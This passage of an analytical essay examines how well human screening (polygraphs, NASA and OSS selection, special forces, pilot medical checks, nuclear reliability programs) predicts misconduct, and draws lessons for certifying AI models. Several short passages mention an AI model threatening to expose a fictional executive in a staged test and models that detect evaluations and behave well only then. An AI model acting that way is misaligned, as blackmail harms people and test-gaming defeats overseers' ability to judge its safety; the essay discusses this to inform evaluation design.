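There is less evidence for deterrence. The National Research Council thought polygraphs probably deter some people, but found strikingly little research on the question. A later study by the National Science Foundation and the White House science office also concluded that the polygraph has value as a deterrent. The effect depends on people believing that the test works, and a trained foreign agent is probably less likely to believe this than an ordinary employee. Officials who believe it may also relax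 other precautions. So the agency needs potential spies to overestimate the test without its own managers doing the same, which is hard because both groups see the same news about it.

Deterrence also has to outweigh the harm to loyal staff. At one time the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, sometimes for years. In 2006 the Department of Energy stopped screening people without a specific cause, though it kept random tests. The department estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 employees would remain subject to testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

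### Polygraphs in 2025 and 2026

Other agencies still use polygraphs routinely. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reports that officials with access to top-secret files or special programs take one every few years to renew their clearances. The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* reports that in 2025 FBI Director Kash Patel, concerned about leaks, also made a number of staff take polygraphs, including over two dozen of his current and former bodyguards.

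In the summer of 2026, investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 members of the military's Joint Staff after journalists reported on munitions shortages during the Iran war. Swan, Entous and Haberman report in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* that investigators asked the staff members whether they had given classified information to the press, and asked specifically about the munitions. These tests were closer to a criminal investigation than to ordinary screening, because few people had the information and the questions were specific.

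Two sources told CBS News that nobody failed the questions about leaking, which is a little surprising. A polygraph with 95 percent specificity would fail two or three of 50 innocent people on average, and the chance of it failing none would be only about 8 percent. Either the test wrongly flags very few people or the examiners used a lenient threshold. If the threshold was lenient, passing did little to rule out a leaker.

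The Pentagon is also spending $31 million on a project to build better machines, according to Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026). The project includes scoring algorithms and thermal cameras that can detect changes in blood flow. The agency in charge says its current work doesn't include chatbots or the analysis of faces and voices. In July an official had said the project's AI models were trained mainly on laboratory studies of volunteers. The 2003 review found that laboratory studies tend to overstate accuracy.

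### When half the candidates have the flaw

Because spies are rare, false alarms are the main problem for security agencies. If a harmful disposition is common, the main problem with the same test is missed cases. Suppose 500 of 1,000 candidates have the disposition. With 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, the test flags 400 of them and 25 of the others, so about 94 percent of the candidates who fail have the disposition. But 100 of the 575 who pass, or about 17 percent, also have it.

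Bayes' rule is easier to follow with odds. Failing this test multiplies the odds that someone has the flaw by 16, which is 0.80 divided by 0.05. Passing it divides the odds by 4.75. These two factors stay the same whatever the base rate, but the resulting risk varies greatly with it.

| Have the flaw before testing | Have it among those who fail | Have it among those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 1 in 47,500 |
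| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1 in 4,750 |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 1 in 470 |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 1 in 44 |
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 1 in 6 |

### The unknown base rate for AI models

Researchers can at least put rough limits on the base rate for human staff. The National Research Council counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 people who had worked as FBI agents. It concluded that major threats almost certainly made up far less than 1 percent of staff in the security agencies, even if many were never caught.

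No comparable record exists for AI models. Employees have separate upbringings and motives, so one spy in an office is weak evidence about the others, but advanced models come from a few developers who use similar training methods. If one of those methods produces a harmful disposition, most of the models may have it, and otherwise perhaps none do. A million copies of one model don't help establish the base rate either, because they all have the same disposition.

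The rate also depends on what counts as a flaw. Many models might misbehave in at least one staged scenario, as Claude did when it threatened to expose the fictional executive. A stable tendency to sabotage an employer whenever nobody is watching may be much rarer, but would also be much harder to detect.

In principle, testers could estimate how common the flaw is from the share of models that fail. With the test above, 5 percent would fail if none had the flaw, and 42.5 percent would fail if half did. But this calculation requires knowing the test's sensitivity and specificity, and measuring those requires models already known to have the flaw or lack it. For the dispositions that worry people most, it is hard to be sure that those models resemble the ones a developer wants to certify.

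Base rates of 50 percent and 1 in 10,000 for AI models are therefore both assumptions. How well a test must predict behavior, the first disputed point, depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth. Human vetting can look successful partly because nearly everyone who goes through it was loyal to begin with. Someone who certified AI models with an equally good test might be wrong about one in six of them.

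### Testing in stages

Doctors often screen for a rare disease with a cheap test, then give a more accurate one to those who test positive, such as a biopsy after a mammogram. The agency with 100,000 staff could do something similar. Suppose the 5,008 people who failed the first test take a second one that is equally accurate, and that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. About 250 innocent people and six spies would fail again. After a third such test, about 12 innocent people and five spies would remain, a manageable number to investigate. But the other five spies would have passed one of the tests, whereas a single test would have missed only two.

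If the flaw is common, it makes more sense to retest those who pass and reject anyone who fails any test. A second independent test would cut the 575 candidates who passed in the second example to 471, of whom 20 have the flaw. A third would leave 433, of whom four have it, or just under 1 percent. The three tests together would reject about 71 of the 500 sound candidates.

Federal agencies mostly used the first arrangement and did not normally investigate further when someone passed the polygraph. The National Research Council knew of no second test more accurate than the polygraph. It also understood that the Department of Energy's follow-up investigations almost always cleared people who had not confessed.

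These calculations work only if the tests' errors are unrelated. A spy who has learned to control his reactions will probably pass a second polygraph too, and a model that behaves well because it detects one test may detect the next. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as a polygraph and a background investigation, should work better than repeating one test. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to expect this, but found no serious research testing it.

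## Can screening choose the trustworthy, or only exclude the unfit?

Employers use most of the tests described so far to reject people with disqualifying problems. Psychologists call this select-out. Select-in means choosing the people with the traits a job needs from those who remain. Space agencies and special forces have tried harder than most employers to select in. They have some evidence that it improves performance, but almost none that it improves conduct.

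### Two kinds of evidence

To justify select-out, an employer has to show that a condition makes people unfit for the job and that examiners can recognize it. Common sense can support part of that case. Banks (1995) argues in *The Office of Strategic Services Psychological Selection Program* that an agency can reject an agent with a history of psychotic episodes on logical grounds, without a field trial.

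Select-in is harder to justify, because the employer has to show that people with more of some trait do better than other acceptable candidates. Intuition is a poor guide to which traits help. Banks gives the example of a talkative recruit, who might let secrets slip but might also get more information out of people than a quiet one would.

Select-out usually works with a pass mark, and candidates gain nothing by scoring far above it. Nuclear reliability programs and pilots' medical examinations mainly work this way. Select-in ranks people, so small differences between healthy candidates can decide who gets the job. According to *Screening for Psychopathology Versus Selecting for Suitability*, a NASA presentation, the law also treats the two differently, because psychiatric screening, unlike suitability testing, is a medical procedure.

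### Choosing astronauts

NASA set psychological requirements in 1958, and the next year the candidates for Mercury, the first American program to put people in space, went through psychiatric interviews and many personality and intelligence tests. But *Forty Years of Psychological and Psychiatric Selection of NASA Astronauts* reports that for many years afterward the agency screened applicants only for mental disorder. Patricia Santy, a psychiatrist who worked for NASA, later argued that the agency had underused what psychologists could tell it about candidates, then played it down, and finally ignored it.

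Even NASA's psychiatric screening had no standard method until the agency introduced a structured interview. Before that, two psychiatrists could ask the same applicant different questions and reach different conclusions. *Results of the psychiatric, select-out evaluation of US astronaut applications* describes a trial of the structured interview on 106 applicants.

Plans for a space station revived interest in select-in screening, because a crew that gets along for a two-week shuttle flight may not do so for six months. *Critical Astronaut Proficiencies Required for Long-Duration Space Flight* (Galarza and Holland, 1999) analyzed the job and found that teamwork and group-living skills mattered more on long missions than on short ones. NASA then updated its tests and interviews to assess those skills.

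The evidence that the new tests work is thin. *Selecting Astronauts for Long-Duration Space Missions* (Galarza and Holland, 1999) reports that scores on personality and biographical questionnaires were related to ratings by experts and interviewers. In a European study, two of the personality scales, achievement and vitality, had correlations of 0.19 and 0.18 with the overall rating that a panel gave candidates after the final interview. These results show that the tests agree somewhat with people who judge candidates, but they don't show how anyone behaved in space.

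Better evidence may be impossible to get because there are so few astronauts. In 2009 NASA invited 120 of 3,535 applicants for assessment and hired nine. If it followed those nine and found a correlation of 0.30 between their test scores and later performance, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.45 to 0.80. The test could therefore predict performance very well, not at all, or in the wrong direction. With 100 astronauts the interval would narrow to between 0.11 and 0.47, but NASA would need many years to recruit that many, and the missions would change in the meantime.

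NASA now keeps the two methods apart. A psychiatrist decides whether the applicant has a disqualifying diagnosis. Such diagnoses have historically ruled out about 2 percent of applicants. Psychologists separately rate suitability, and the selection board treats that rating as advice. European candidates take aptitude tests first, and those who pass then do group exercises and interviews. In Live Science's *The Right (Mental) Stuff*, a psychologist on NASA's selection panel says they want the "right stuff" but also try to remove people with the "wrong stuff".

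### Lisa Nowak

On February 5, 2007, police in Florida arrested Lisa Nowak, an astronaut who had flown on the space shuttle seven months earlier. She had driven from Houston to confront a woman who was dating another astronaut, and attacked her with pepper spray. She later pleaded guilty to burglary and battery.

An internal review by NASA (2007) describes a thorough selection process, with four to six hours of standardized tests and four hours of interviews. The reviewers found no sign of trouble in Nowak's medical and behavioral records. Colleagues called her private, organized and very capable, though sometimes demanding. Some recalled that she had been rude to workers at a public appearance in October and a little disappointed in December when another astronaut got a place on a flight, but the same could be true of many people who never attack anyone.

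A committee of mostly military and government doctors then examined astronauts' health care for NASA (2007). It concluded that neither initial screening nor repeated evaluation can predict an "act of passion", although both can identify people at higher risk in time for someone to help. NASA said it agreed. The committee had not looked at Nowak's records, so its conclusion was a general professional judgment.

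The committee also found that psychologists gave applicants select-in tests, but NASA used the results "rarely and inconsistently". The agency either had no written criteria and comparison data or did not supply them. After joining, astronauts had no further psychological evaluation unless NASA chose them for a long mission.

People at NASA told the committee about problems that no entry test would have caught. The committee heard of two occasions when flight surgeons or fellow astronauts raised safety concerns about a drunk crew member before a flight, and local managers let the person fly anyway. It also heard many accounts of risky behavior that other astronauts knew about but nobody acted on. Staff feared that colleagues would shun them for speaking up. The chief of the Astronaut Office was supposed to write more than 100 appraisals a year, but often went years without writing any. These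 accounts came from interviews with volunteers and staff, including 14 astronauts, so they don't show how common the problems were.

NASA agreed to adopt a code of conduct and add a behavioral health assessment to the annual physical. NASA Office of Inspector General (2010) later found that the agency had met the intent of 28 of the committee's 30 recommendations. Most of the recommendations concerned the treatment and supervision of people who were already astronauts.

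### Choosing secret agents

The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American intelligence agency of the Second World War, had far more recruits to study than NASA. It had been hiring quickly, without professional screening, and some of its people coped badly overseas. In late 1943 it borrowed the British Army's idea of having psychologists live with officer candidates in the countryside while testing them.

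Groups of about 18 recruits spent three days at Station S, an estate outside Washington. Each recruit had to invent a life story and keep it up the whole time. In the construction test, a recruit had ten minutes to build a large box with two helpers, who secretly worked for the staff. One was incompetent and the other kept criticizing. Nobody ever finished in time, and several recruits physically attacked the helpers. In the interrogation test, hostile questioners challenged the recruit's cover story and told him he had failed. A friendly staff member then encouraged him to relax and tried to get him to drop his cover.

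*Assessment of Men* (OSS Assessment Staff, 1948) reports that the program examined 5,391 recruits at Station S and Station W, a one-day version in Washington. Staff later collected ratings of how about 1,190 of them had performed overseas. The table shows how the stations' ratings of recruits' fitness for their jobs correlated with four kinds of later rating, for groups of 53 to 178 people.

| Source of the later rating | Station S (three days) | Station W (one day) |
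|---|---|---|
| Assessment staff who interviewed colleagues overseas | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Interviews with colleagues back in the US | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Commanders' written comments | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Interviews at a reassignment center | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The OSS psychologists wrote that none of their calculations showed their screening system to be "of great value". They had always thought the overseas interviews were the best measure, and admitted they were all too ready to believe this once those interviews gave the highest correlations.

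The low correlations were partly due to the later ratings. The four kinds of rating correlated only moderately with one another (0.46 to 0.59), and some commanders gave nearly everyone top marks. Many recruits also got different jobs from the ones the staff had assessed them for. Among 31 people from Station S who got the intended job, the correlation between assessment and colleagues' ratings was 0.39, about twice the figure for the whole group.

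Three days of assessment worked no better than one, and possibly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. The psychologists suspected that they had learned more about each recruit than they could use, because they had only a vague idea of what the jobs involved. They had designed the country program mainly to test emotional stability, social relations and leadership. Yet across both stations, the median correlation between the staff's ratings and later ratings of the same trait was 0.08 for emotional stability and 0.06 for social relations, compared with 0.32 for intelligence, which an ordinary paper test can measure.

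The program may have been better at excluding unfit recruits than at choosing good agents. Banks reports that 52 of roughly 20,000 OSS personnel had psychiatric breakdowns, or one in 385. Of the 2,372 people assessed at Station S, only two did, compared with about six expected at the general rate. The staff had advised against sending one of the two and had serious doubts about the other. The comparison is rough, because Banks calls the 20,000 an estimate and many of the recruits assessed at Station S never went overseas. He judges the program at least moderately successful, which seems fair for excluding fragile recruits but generous for choosing good agents.

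The staff rated motivation, intelligence, leadership, physical ability and several other qualities, but not honesty. A good secret agent had to lie well, and recruits who lied well scored better on the interrogation test.

### Special forces and endurance

Several current selection programs for American special forces descend from Station S. They use an assessment center, a method in which trained observers score candidates on a range of activities against fixed criteria (*Psychological assessment for military selection*). Special forces courses add long marches, heavy loads and little sleep, so fitness and persistence help people finish. Many also include psychological tests.

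Finishing the course shows that someone can keep going when exhausted. It is evidence of integrity only if endurance and integrity tend to go together. Suppose 5 percent of applicants would kill a prisoner if they expected to get away with it. If that tendency is unrelated to endurance, a course that selects the toughest tenth will produce a unit in which 5 percent would do the same. Selecting for mission success could raise that proportion if some of the people most determined to succeed are also the most willing to break rules.

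Nobody has measured the relationship between hard selection and serious crimes, but recent scandals show that such selection doesn't prevent them. In November 2020 the Australian military published the results of a four-year inquiry into its special forces in Afghanistan, led by the judge Paul Brereton. The head of the armed forces admitted a "destructive" culture of impunity (Blenkin and Beatty, *Australian special forces unlawfully killed 39 in Afghanistan*, 2020). Senior soldiers had reportedly made junior ones kill defenseless captives to "blood" them (Dawn, *Australian special forces allegedly killed 39 unarmed Afghans*, 2020). The military referred 19 current and former soldiers for possible prosecution.

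RNZ (2020) reported the military chief's statement that none of the alleged killings happened in the heat of battle, and that everyone the inquiry interviewed understood the laws of war. The inquiry's findings are not convictions, but if the statement is right, the problem wasn't panic or ignorance, and a test of mental toughness would not have found it. A junior soldier under pressure to kill a captive needed to refuse a senior member of his own team, and marching all night with a heavy pack doesn't test whether he would.

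Britain has faced similar allegations. Reid (2025) describes a public inquiry into killings by British special forces in Afghanistan, where lawyers say more than 80 deaths were suspicious. She calls earlier investigations by the army's own police perfunctory.

### The case against culture

Many officers reply that selection is the wrong place to look. *U.S. Special Operations Command Review Found Overemphasis on Combat* (Setzer, 2020) explains that Congress ordered US Special Operations Command to review its culture after a series of misconduct cases, including allegations of sexual assault and unlawful killing. The reviewers found no "systemic ethics problem" but blamed a focus on combat and completing missions at the expense of leadership, discipline and accountability.

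According to Army Times' *Special operations has an entitlement problem* (2020), the review team made 55 week-long site visits and interviewed about 2,000 people. It first asked about ethics but decided within weeks that the real breakdown was in leadership. AP's *Review finds heavy use of commando forces led to ethics slip* links the imbalance to two decades of nearly continuous combat.

This explanation is plausible because it accounts for how a practice like "blooding" could pass from senior soldiers to new ones, which individual bad character does not. But serving troops carried out the visits, and a command has reasons to prefer a finding about overwork to one about the kind of people it recruits. The review also didn't compare people who misbehaved with colleagues in the same units who behaved well. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the difference between them a better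 selection course might have caught.

Culture and selection aren't fully separate, because people who pass the course later become the leaders who set the culture. *Spec Ops Culture Sets Conditions 'Favorable for Inappropriate Behavior,' 4-Star Says* (2020) reports that some trainees developed an "unhealthy sense of entitlement" in entry-level training, where they got separate facilities and special treatment. The review's 16 recommendations covered how the command assesses and selects people as well as how it trains leaders. SOFREP's *It's Not Our Fault* took the advice on psychological testing as a sign that the existing tests were inadequate.

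### Why performance dominates the evidence

Performance is easier to study than serious misconduct, which is rare and often hidden. Performance can be observed every day, and supervisors already have to rate it. The office of the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force did not find that commanders at any level, from platoon to headquarters, had known of the alleged killings in Afghanistan or had reasonable grounds to suspect them. A study that checked selection scores against commanders' ratings could therefore have counted some of the alleged killers as successes, much as one in the 1970s would have counted John Walker.

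Agencies also build select-in tests around the problems they have noticed. NASA needed crews that could live together for months, and the OSS needed agents who could keep a cover story. Integrity tests do focus on conduct, but employers use them mostly to reject applicants, and the retail workers who take them rarely have to refuse an order.

A test that selected for integrity would have to measure something closer to the conduct at issue, such as a candidate's willingness to report a friend or disobey a superior. Researchers would then have to track high and average scorers in the same units, using incident records that didn't depend on their commanders. That would be difficult, but easier for a large army than for a space agency with nine recruits.

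This bears on the first disputed point, how well a test must predict behavior. Even if test scores correlated strongly with doing the job well, that would be no reason to trust a person or an AI system not to misuse the role.

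## Do people tell the truth when honesty costs them the job?

Most of the tests described so far rely partly on what people say about themselves. Applicants know that a bad answer could lose them the job, and many adjust their answers accordingly. The effect on personality questionnaires is modest, but concealment of mental illness is common among airline pilots, who can lose their careers by admitting to it. Such concealment has contributed to at least one disaster.

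### Faking on questionnaires

In experiments, people told to make a good impression can raise their personality scores by about half a standard deviation, enough to move an average person above roughly 69 percent of people who answered honestly. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) compared real applicants with people who weren't applying for a job. The differences were smaller than those found in an earlier analysis of experiments that told people to make a good impression. They were larger on questionnaires that measure the Big Five traits directly than on questionnaires that measure them indirectly.

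Comparing applicants with other people can't prove that applicants fake, because the two groups may really differ. Testing the same person twice avoids this problem. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* pools 20 such studies, in which people tended to describe themselves more favorably when applying for a job. In *Do applicants fake?*, a researcher contacted people after they had applied and asked them to retake the questionnaire honestly. Between 30 and 50 percent had raised their scores as applicants, depending on how large a change counted.

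Psychologists disagree about how much exaggeration harms a test's predictions. Some applicants exaggerate and others don't, which can change how they rank. If everyone exaggerated equally, the ranking would stay the same and the test would work as well as before. Suppose 40 percent of applicants raise their scores by half a standard deviation but are otherwise no different from the rest. If the employer hires the top-scoring tenth, about 61 percent of those hired will have exaggerated. If it rejects only the bottom tenth, 79 percent of those rejected will have answered honestly.

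Integrity tests predicted supervisors' ratings even for people who had taken them as applicants and so had a strong reason to fake their answers. Faking therefore doesn't make the scores useless, though the finding doesn't show how well the tests would work if everyone were honest. Another defense of the tests is that working out what an employer wants to hear is a useful skill, which may be true for a salesperson, but it is a strange skill to reward in someone who will handle secrets.

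The MMPI has validity scales to catch people who present themselves too favorably. The L ("lie") scale consists of questions about small faults that nearly everyone has, so a person who denies almost all of them is probably not being candid. The K scale uses less obvious questions to detect defensiveness. In older versions of the test, psychologists add part of the K score to several clinical scales to correct for problems the person may have played down.

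A high score on these scales is hard to interpret because the person may be hiding something, may be unusually well behaved, or may just want the job. An employer can't reject everyone who answers defensively, because so many successful candidates do. The scales can show that someone is guarded, but not what they are guarded about.

Another approach is to make applicants choose between statements that sound equally flattering. Scores on such tests rise by only about 0.06 of a standard deviation when the stakes are high. But this format doesn't help with factual questions, such as whether a pilot has ever had treatment for depression.

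### Germanwings Flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the 27-year-old co-pilot of a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, waited until the captain left the cockpit. He then set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and kept the door locked until the plane hit a mountain in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. According to the *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, the French air accident authority, he had briefly selected the same altitude while alone in the cockpit on the outward flight that morning.

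In 2008 Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, accepted 384 of 6,530 applicants for pilot training. It used ability tests, an assessment center, simulator exercises and interviews, including some with psychologists. Lubitz went through the selection early that year and received an unrestricted medical certificate in April. In August he developed severe depression, with suicidal thoughts.

He suspended his training in November, and the following April Lufthansa's aeromedical center declined to renew his certificate. In July 2009 his psychiatrist reported that he had recovered, and a psychiatrist working for the center agreed. The center then issued a certificate that would become invalid if the depression returned.

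The medical checks worked the first time, because the center knew about the illness and kept Lubitz grounded until his doctors said it was over. But the new certificate didn't require him to see a psychiatrist regularly. The doctors who examined him each year knew his history and assessed his mental health by talking to him and watching how he behaved. They noticed nothing wrong, though he may have had no visible symptoms at his last examination, in July 2014.

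In December 2014 Lubitz began seeing doctors about poor sleep and vision problems that had no physical cause. In February 2015 a doctor referred him for psychiatric treatment, and his psychiatrist prescribed an antidepressant. On March 10 the doctor who had referred him suspected psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Doctors wrote him several sick notes, but he didn't give all of them to Germanwings. He withheld one dated March 12 that covered 19 days, including the day of the crash.

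His doctors didn't tell the airline or the aviation authorities either. German law allowed up to a year in prison for breaching a patient's confidentiality. It made an exception for imminent danger but didn't define the term. The doctors probably assumed he would stay home. None of the pilots who flew with him reported concerns. Airline pilots may fly with the same colleague only a few times, so they have little chance to notice a change.

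Lubitz had financial reasons to keep quiet about his illness. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training. If he had become permanently unfit to fly, his insurance would have paid him about €59,000 once, with nothing to replace his future income. In a December 2014 email, he wrote that the condition on his medical certificate, which stemmed from an earlier illness, was making it hard to buy better cover. He therefore had more to lose financially by admitting that he was ill again.

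He may also have been too ill to judge his own fitness. Most of the experts the BEA consulted thought the medical records were consistent with a psychotic depression, although the diagnosis is uncertain because his relatives and doctors declined interviews. European rules relied on pilots to seek an aviation doctor's advice when their health got worse between examinations. That is reasonable for a problem like a bad back, but a mental illness can damage the judgment the rule depends on.

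### How many pilots hide their symptoms

*Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts* (Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2015 anonymous online survey of airline pilots. Of the 1,848 who answered a standard depression questionnaire, 12.6 percent scored above the threshold for depression. About 4 percent reported thoughts in the past two weeks of hurting themselves or being better off dead. Only 3.1 percent said a doctor had ever diagnosed them with depression.

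The 12.6 percent figure is uncertain because pilots chose whether to take part and the questionnaire wrongly flags about 12 percent of people who aren't depressed. If it makes mistakes at the same rate with pilots, the survey's result would fit a true depression rate of less than 1 percent. It may well make fewer, in which case more of the flagged pilots really were depressed, but we can't work out how many from the survey alone.

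Answers about suicide also depend on how the question is asked. In *Pilot mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic*, six pilots reported current or recent suicidal thoughts on the same questionnaire. Interviewers identified three pilots with such thoughts, including one who had not reported them on the questionnaire, and considered none of the three at risk of suicide.

Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,220 pilots anonymously through their union for *Mental health of airline pilots in France*. About 28 percent said they had not reported psychological symptoms to their medical examiner because they feared losing their certificate, and 54 percent said they would report symptoms if doing so could not affect their career.

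Among pilots who answered the question, 68 percent of those with high anxiety scores had kept symptoms from the examiner, compared with 27 percent of those with normal scores. An examiner who relied on what pilots said would therefore hear about symptoms from at most about a third of the very anxious ones. Anxiety may lead pilots to hide symptoms, but hiding symptoms and going without treatment could also make them more anxious.

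*Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* (Hoffman, Patel and colleagues, 2023) found that 56 percent of 3,765 US pilots and 55 percent of 1,405 Canadian pilots had at some time avoided health care because they feared losing the right to fly. The surveys covered anyone with a pilot's license, including people who fly as a hobby. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the figure among US civilians was 66 percent for paid pilots and 44 percent for unpaid ones. We would expect this difference if people conceal more when they have more to lose, although paid pilots also have more medical examinations to worry about.

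*Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* reports that 72 percent of the pilots surveyed had avoided care and 42.5 percent had withheld information during medical screening. Pilots with a grievance about the medical system may have been more likely to respond, which would make these figures too high.

Blood and tissue samples can reveal drug use that pilots didn't report. The BEA cites a 2003 study of 61 pilots who died in US civil aviation accidents between 1990 and 2001 and had traces of common antidepressants in their bodies. Only seven had ever reported a disqualifying psychological condition to the authorities, and only three of those seven had reported taking the drugs. These figures don't show that depression or antidepressants caused the crashes. But *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that in 2015, health problems the pilot had not reported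 played a part in 5 percent of fatal accidents in US general aviation, which excludes scheduled airlines.

Together, these surveys suggest that pilots change what they tell a medical examiner when the examination can end their career. Anonymous surveys probably get franker answers, but an airline can learn from them only roughly how many of its pilots are unwell, not which ones to ground. Agencies have tried using the polygraph to avoid relying on self-report, but it isn't accurate enough for that.

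This evidence is relevant to the dispute over whether examiners can detect concealment. An AI model that can recognize a test may be in a similar position to the pilots if its developer uses the result to decide whether to release or retrain it.

### Testing pilots more or making honesty cheaper

Aviation doctors in some European countries use a "1 percent rule", which allows a pilot to fly if the risk of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1 percent a year. The rule starts from a target of one fatal accident per ten million flying hours. Pilot failure should cause at most a tenth of those accidents, and medical incapacitation at most a tenth of those caused by pilot failure, so incapacitation should cause no more than one fatal accident per billion hours. But incapacitation is mainly dangerous during critical phases such as takeoff and landing, which make up about a tenth of the flight,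 and the second pilot should fail to take over at most once in 100 times. A pilot can therefore become incapacitated once per million hours without exceeding the target. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, so the limit for one pilot is about 1 percent a year.

A second pilot can't prevent a deliberate crash if the first has locked them out of the cockpit. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, therefore argued that the 1 percent annual risk limit should be at least 100 times stricter, or 0.01 percent, for mental disorders that might lead a pilot to crash on purpose. Even that would allow about 14 cases a year among the world's estimated 140,000 airline pilots. No psychological examination comes close to showing that a particular pilot's risk is that low.

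The BEA proposed closer follow-up for pilots with a history of mental illness rather than in-depth testing of every pilot. Most of the specialists it consulted thought testing everyone would accomplish little, because sudden psychosis is rare and unpredictable and a patient can pretend to be well. On its own, closer follow-up would give pilots another reason to hide their history. The BEA wanted airlines and regulators to combine it with financial protection for pilots who lose their licenses, supervised use of antidepressants and more peer support.

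European Regulation 2018/1042 now requires airlines to have pilots psychologically assessed before they start working on regular commercial flights. This probably would not have stopped Lubitz. He joined Germanwings in December 2013 and qualified as a co-pilot in June 2014, about five years after he recovered from his first depression and six months before he became ill again.

In the United States, a committee that advised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2015 opposed additional psychological testing and favored peer support, in which trained volunteer pilots take confidential calls from colleagues and direct them to treatment. Project Wingman, the program for American Airlines pilots, received three to five calls a day at the time of the French investigation. Germanwings pilots also had access to a peer support program, but investigators found no record that Lubitz had contacted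 it.

The number of calls shows that pilots use the programs, but not that the programs prevent accidents. The BEA tried to find out how well the programs worked but couldn't get precise figures, partly because the calls are confidential. Pilots also have to decide that they need help. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots* cites evidence that they tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues'.

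In October 2023 Joseph Emerson, an off-duty Alaska Airlines pilot, tried to shut down the engines of another airline's plane while riding in its cockpit. He told police that he had been struggling with depression and had taken psychedelic mushrooms about two days earlier. The FAA then set up a committee on mental health. In 2024 the committee recommended making it easier for pilots to disclose problems and get treatment without losing their careers.

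Governments can also require doctors to report unfit pilots, as Canada, Israel and Norway do. In Lubitz's case, a report from any of several doctors might have grounded him. But pilots may then stop seeing doctors. Lubitz may have consulted so many partly because he trusted them to say nothing. In the survey by Hoffman and colleagues, Canadian pilots were no more likely than American ones to avoid care, which is slightly reassuring. However, the survey wasn't designed to test the reporting rule's effect, and more than half of the pilots in both countries avoided care.

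Employers can reduce what workers lose by being honest. EDF, the French power company, moves nuclear plant workers who become medically unfit to other jobs on the same salary. Its doctors told the BEA they were confident that unfit employees would come forward. But the French national railway was also confident that it could detect unfit drivers, even though its drivers worry about the medical and may lose income if they fail it. Neither company would know about employees who had hidden an illness.

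Australia has let some pilots fly while taking antidepressants since 1987, which removes one reason to hide an illness or refuse treatment. A study there compared 481 holders of aviation medical certificates who were taking the drugs with a matched group who weren't. The medicated group had 18 accidents and 113 less serious incidents, compared with 15 and 131 in the other group. None of the differences was statistically significant. With so few accidents, the study couldn't rule out an accident rate twice as high in the medicated group, assuming the groups were the same size and flew about as much. Unlike the call figures for peer support, though, the study did measure accidents.

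## Do reliability programs keep unsafe people from nuclear weapons?

The US nuclear reliability programs have removed tens of thousands of people from nuclear duties, so they do find some unsafe people. Nobody knows how many they miss. Like the medical rules for airline pilots, the programs depend on people reporting their own problems, and they also ask colleagues to report one another. In some of the worst cases, colleagues had seen alarming behavior and kept quiet.

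### From investigation to removal

The US armed forces set up their Personnel Reliability Program in the early 1960s. It covered about 66,500 people in 1990, according to *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a letter to the secretary of defense from GAO, the audit agency of Congress.

The certifying official is usually the unit's commander or a supervisor. That official decides whether to certify a candidate after a clearance investigation, a review of health and personnel records, an interview and a drug test. Candidates also have to show the potential to do the job competently.

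The Department of Defense gives officials a long list of warning signs, such as unexplained wealth or a pattern of breaking rules, along with circumstances that might excuse each one. A few findings automatically rule a candidate out, including any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks. Otherwise the official makes an "overall common sense judgment". Meehl would call this a clinical prediction, although the official usually has no clinical training.

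Supervisors and colleagues keep watching members after certification, and the official must observe them often. For members who work out of sight, the official has to find substitutes, such as extra interviews, drug tests or credit checks.

If a doubt comes up about a member, the official can suspend them for up to three months at first and up to a year in total. If the member no longer meets the standards, the official decertifies them and explains why in writing, and a reviewing official has to approve the decision. GAO points out that removal is not a punishment, which should make people more willing to report themselves. But removal goes on their permanent record, so they may see it as much like a punishment.

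### Who sees a psychologist

The military program requires a psychological examination only when something prompts it. New candidates get a mental health consultation only "when indicated". The program suspends members suspected of suicidal behavior until a mental health assessment is complete. Someone removed for an alcohol disorder needs a psychological evaluation before returning. A member with complete records and no incidents could therefore serve for years without seeing a psychologist.

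This is a long-standing policy. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Regulation* (2006) had the same "when indicated" rule, and in 1992 GAO described psychological screening as something the services did "if necessary". An Army course on transporting nuclear weapons justified the policy on the grounds that human behavior is so unpredictable that it "precludes any positive test of reliability", so officials may presume that someone is reliable unless there is evidence to the contrary.

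The Department of Energy takes a different approach in its Human Reliability Program, which it formed in 2004 from two older programs. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, requires every candidate to take a psychological test and have a semi-structured interview. Members repeat the interview at each yearly recertification and the test every third year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for civilian reactors also require a psychological assessment before anyone gets unescorted access to the protected parts of a plant.

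As with screening for spies, testing everyone would produce many false alarms. If 100 of the 66,510 people in the military program in 1990 were dangerous, a test with 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity would flag 80 of them and about 3,320 people who were not dangerous. The program removed only 1,900 people that year for all reasons.

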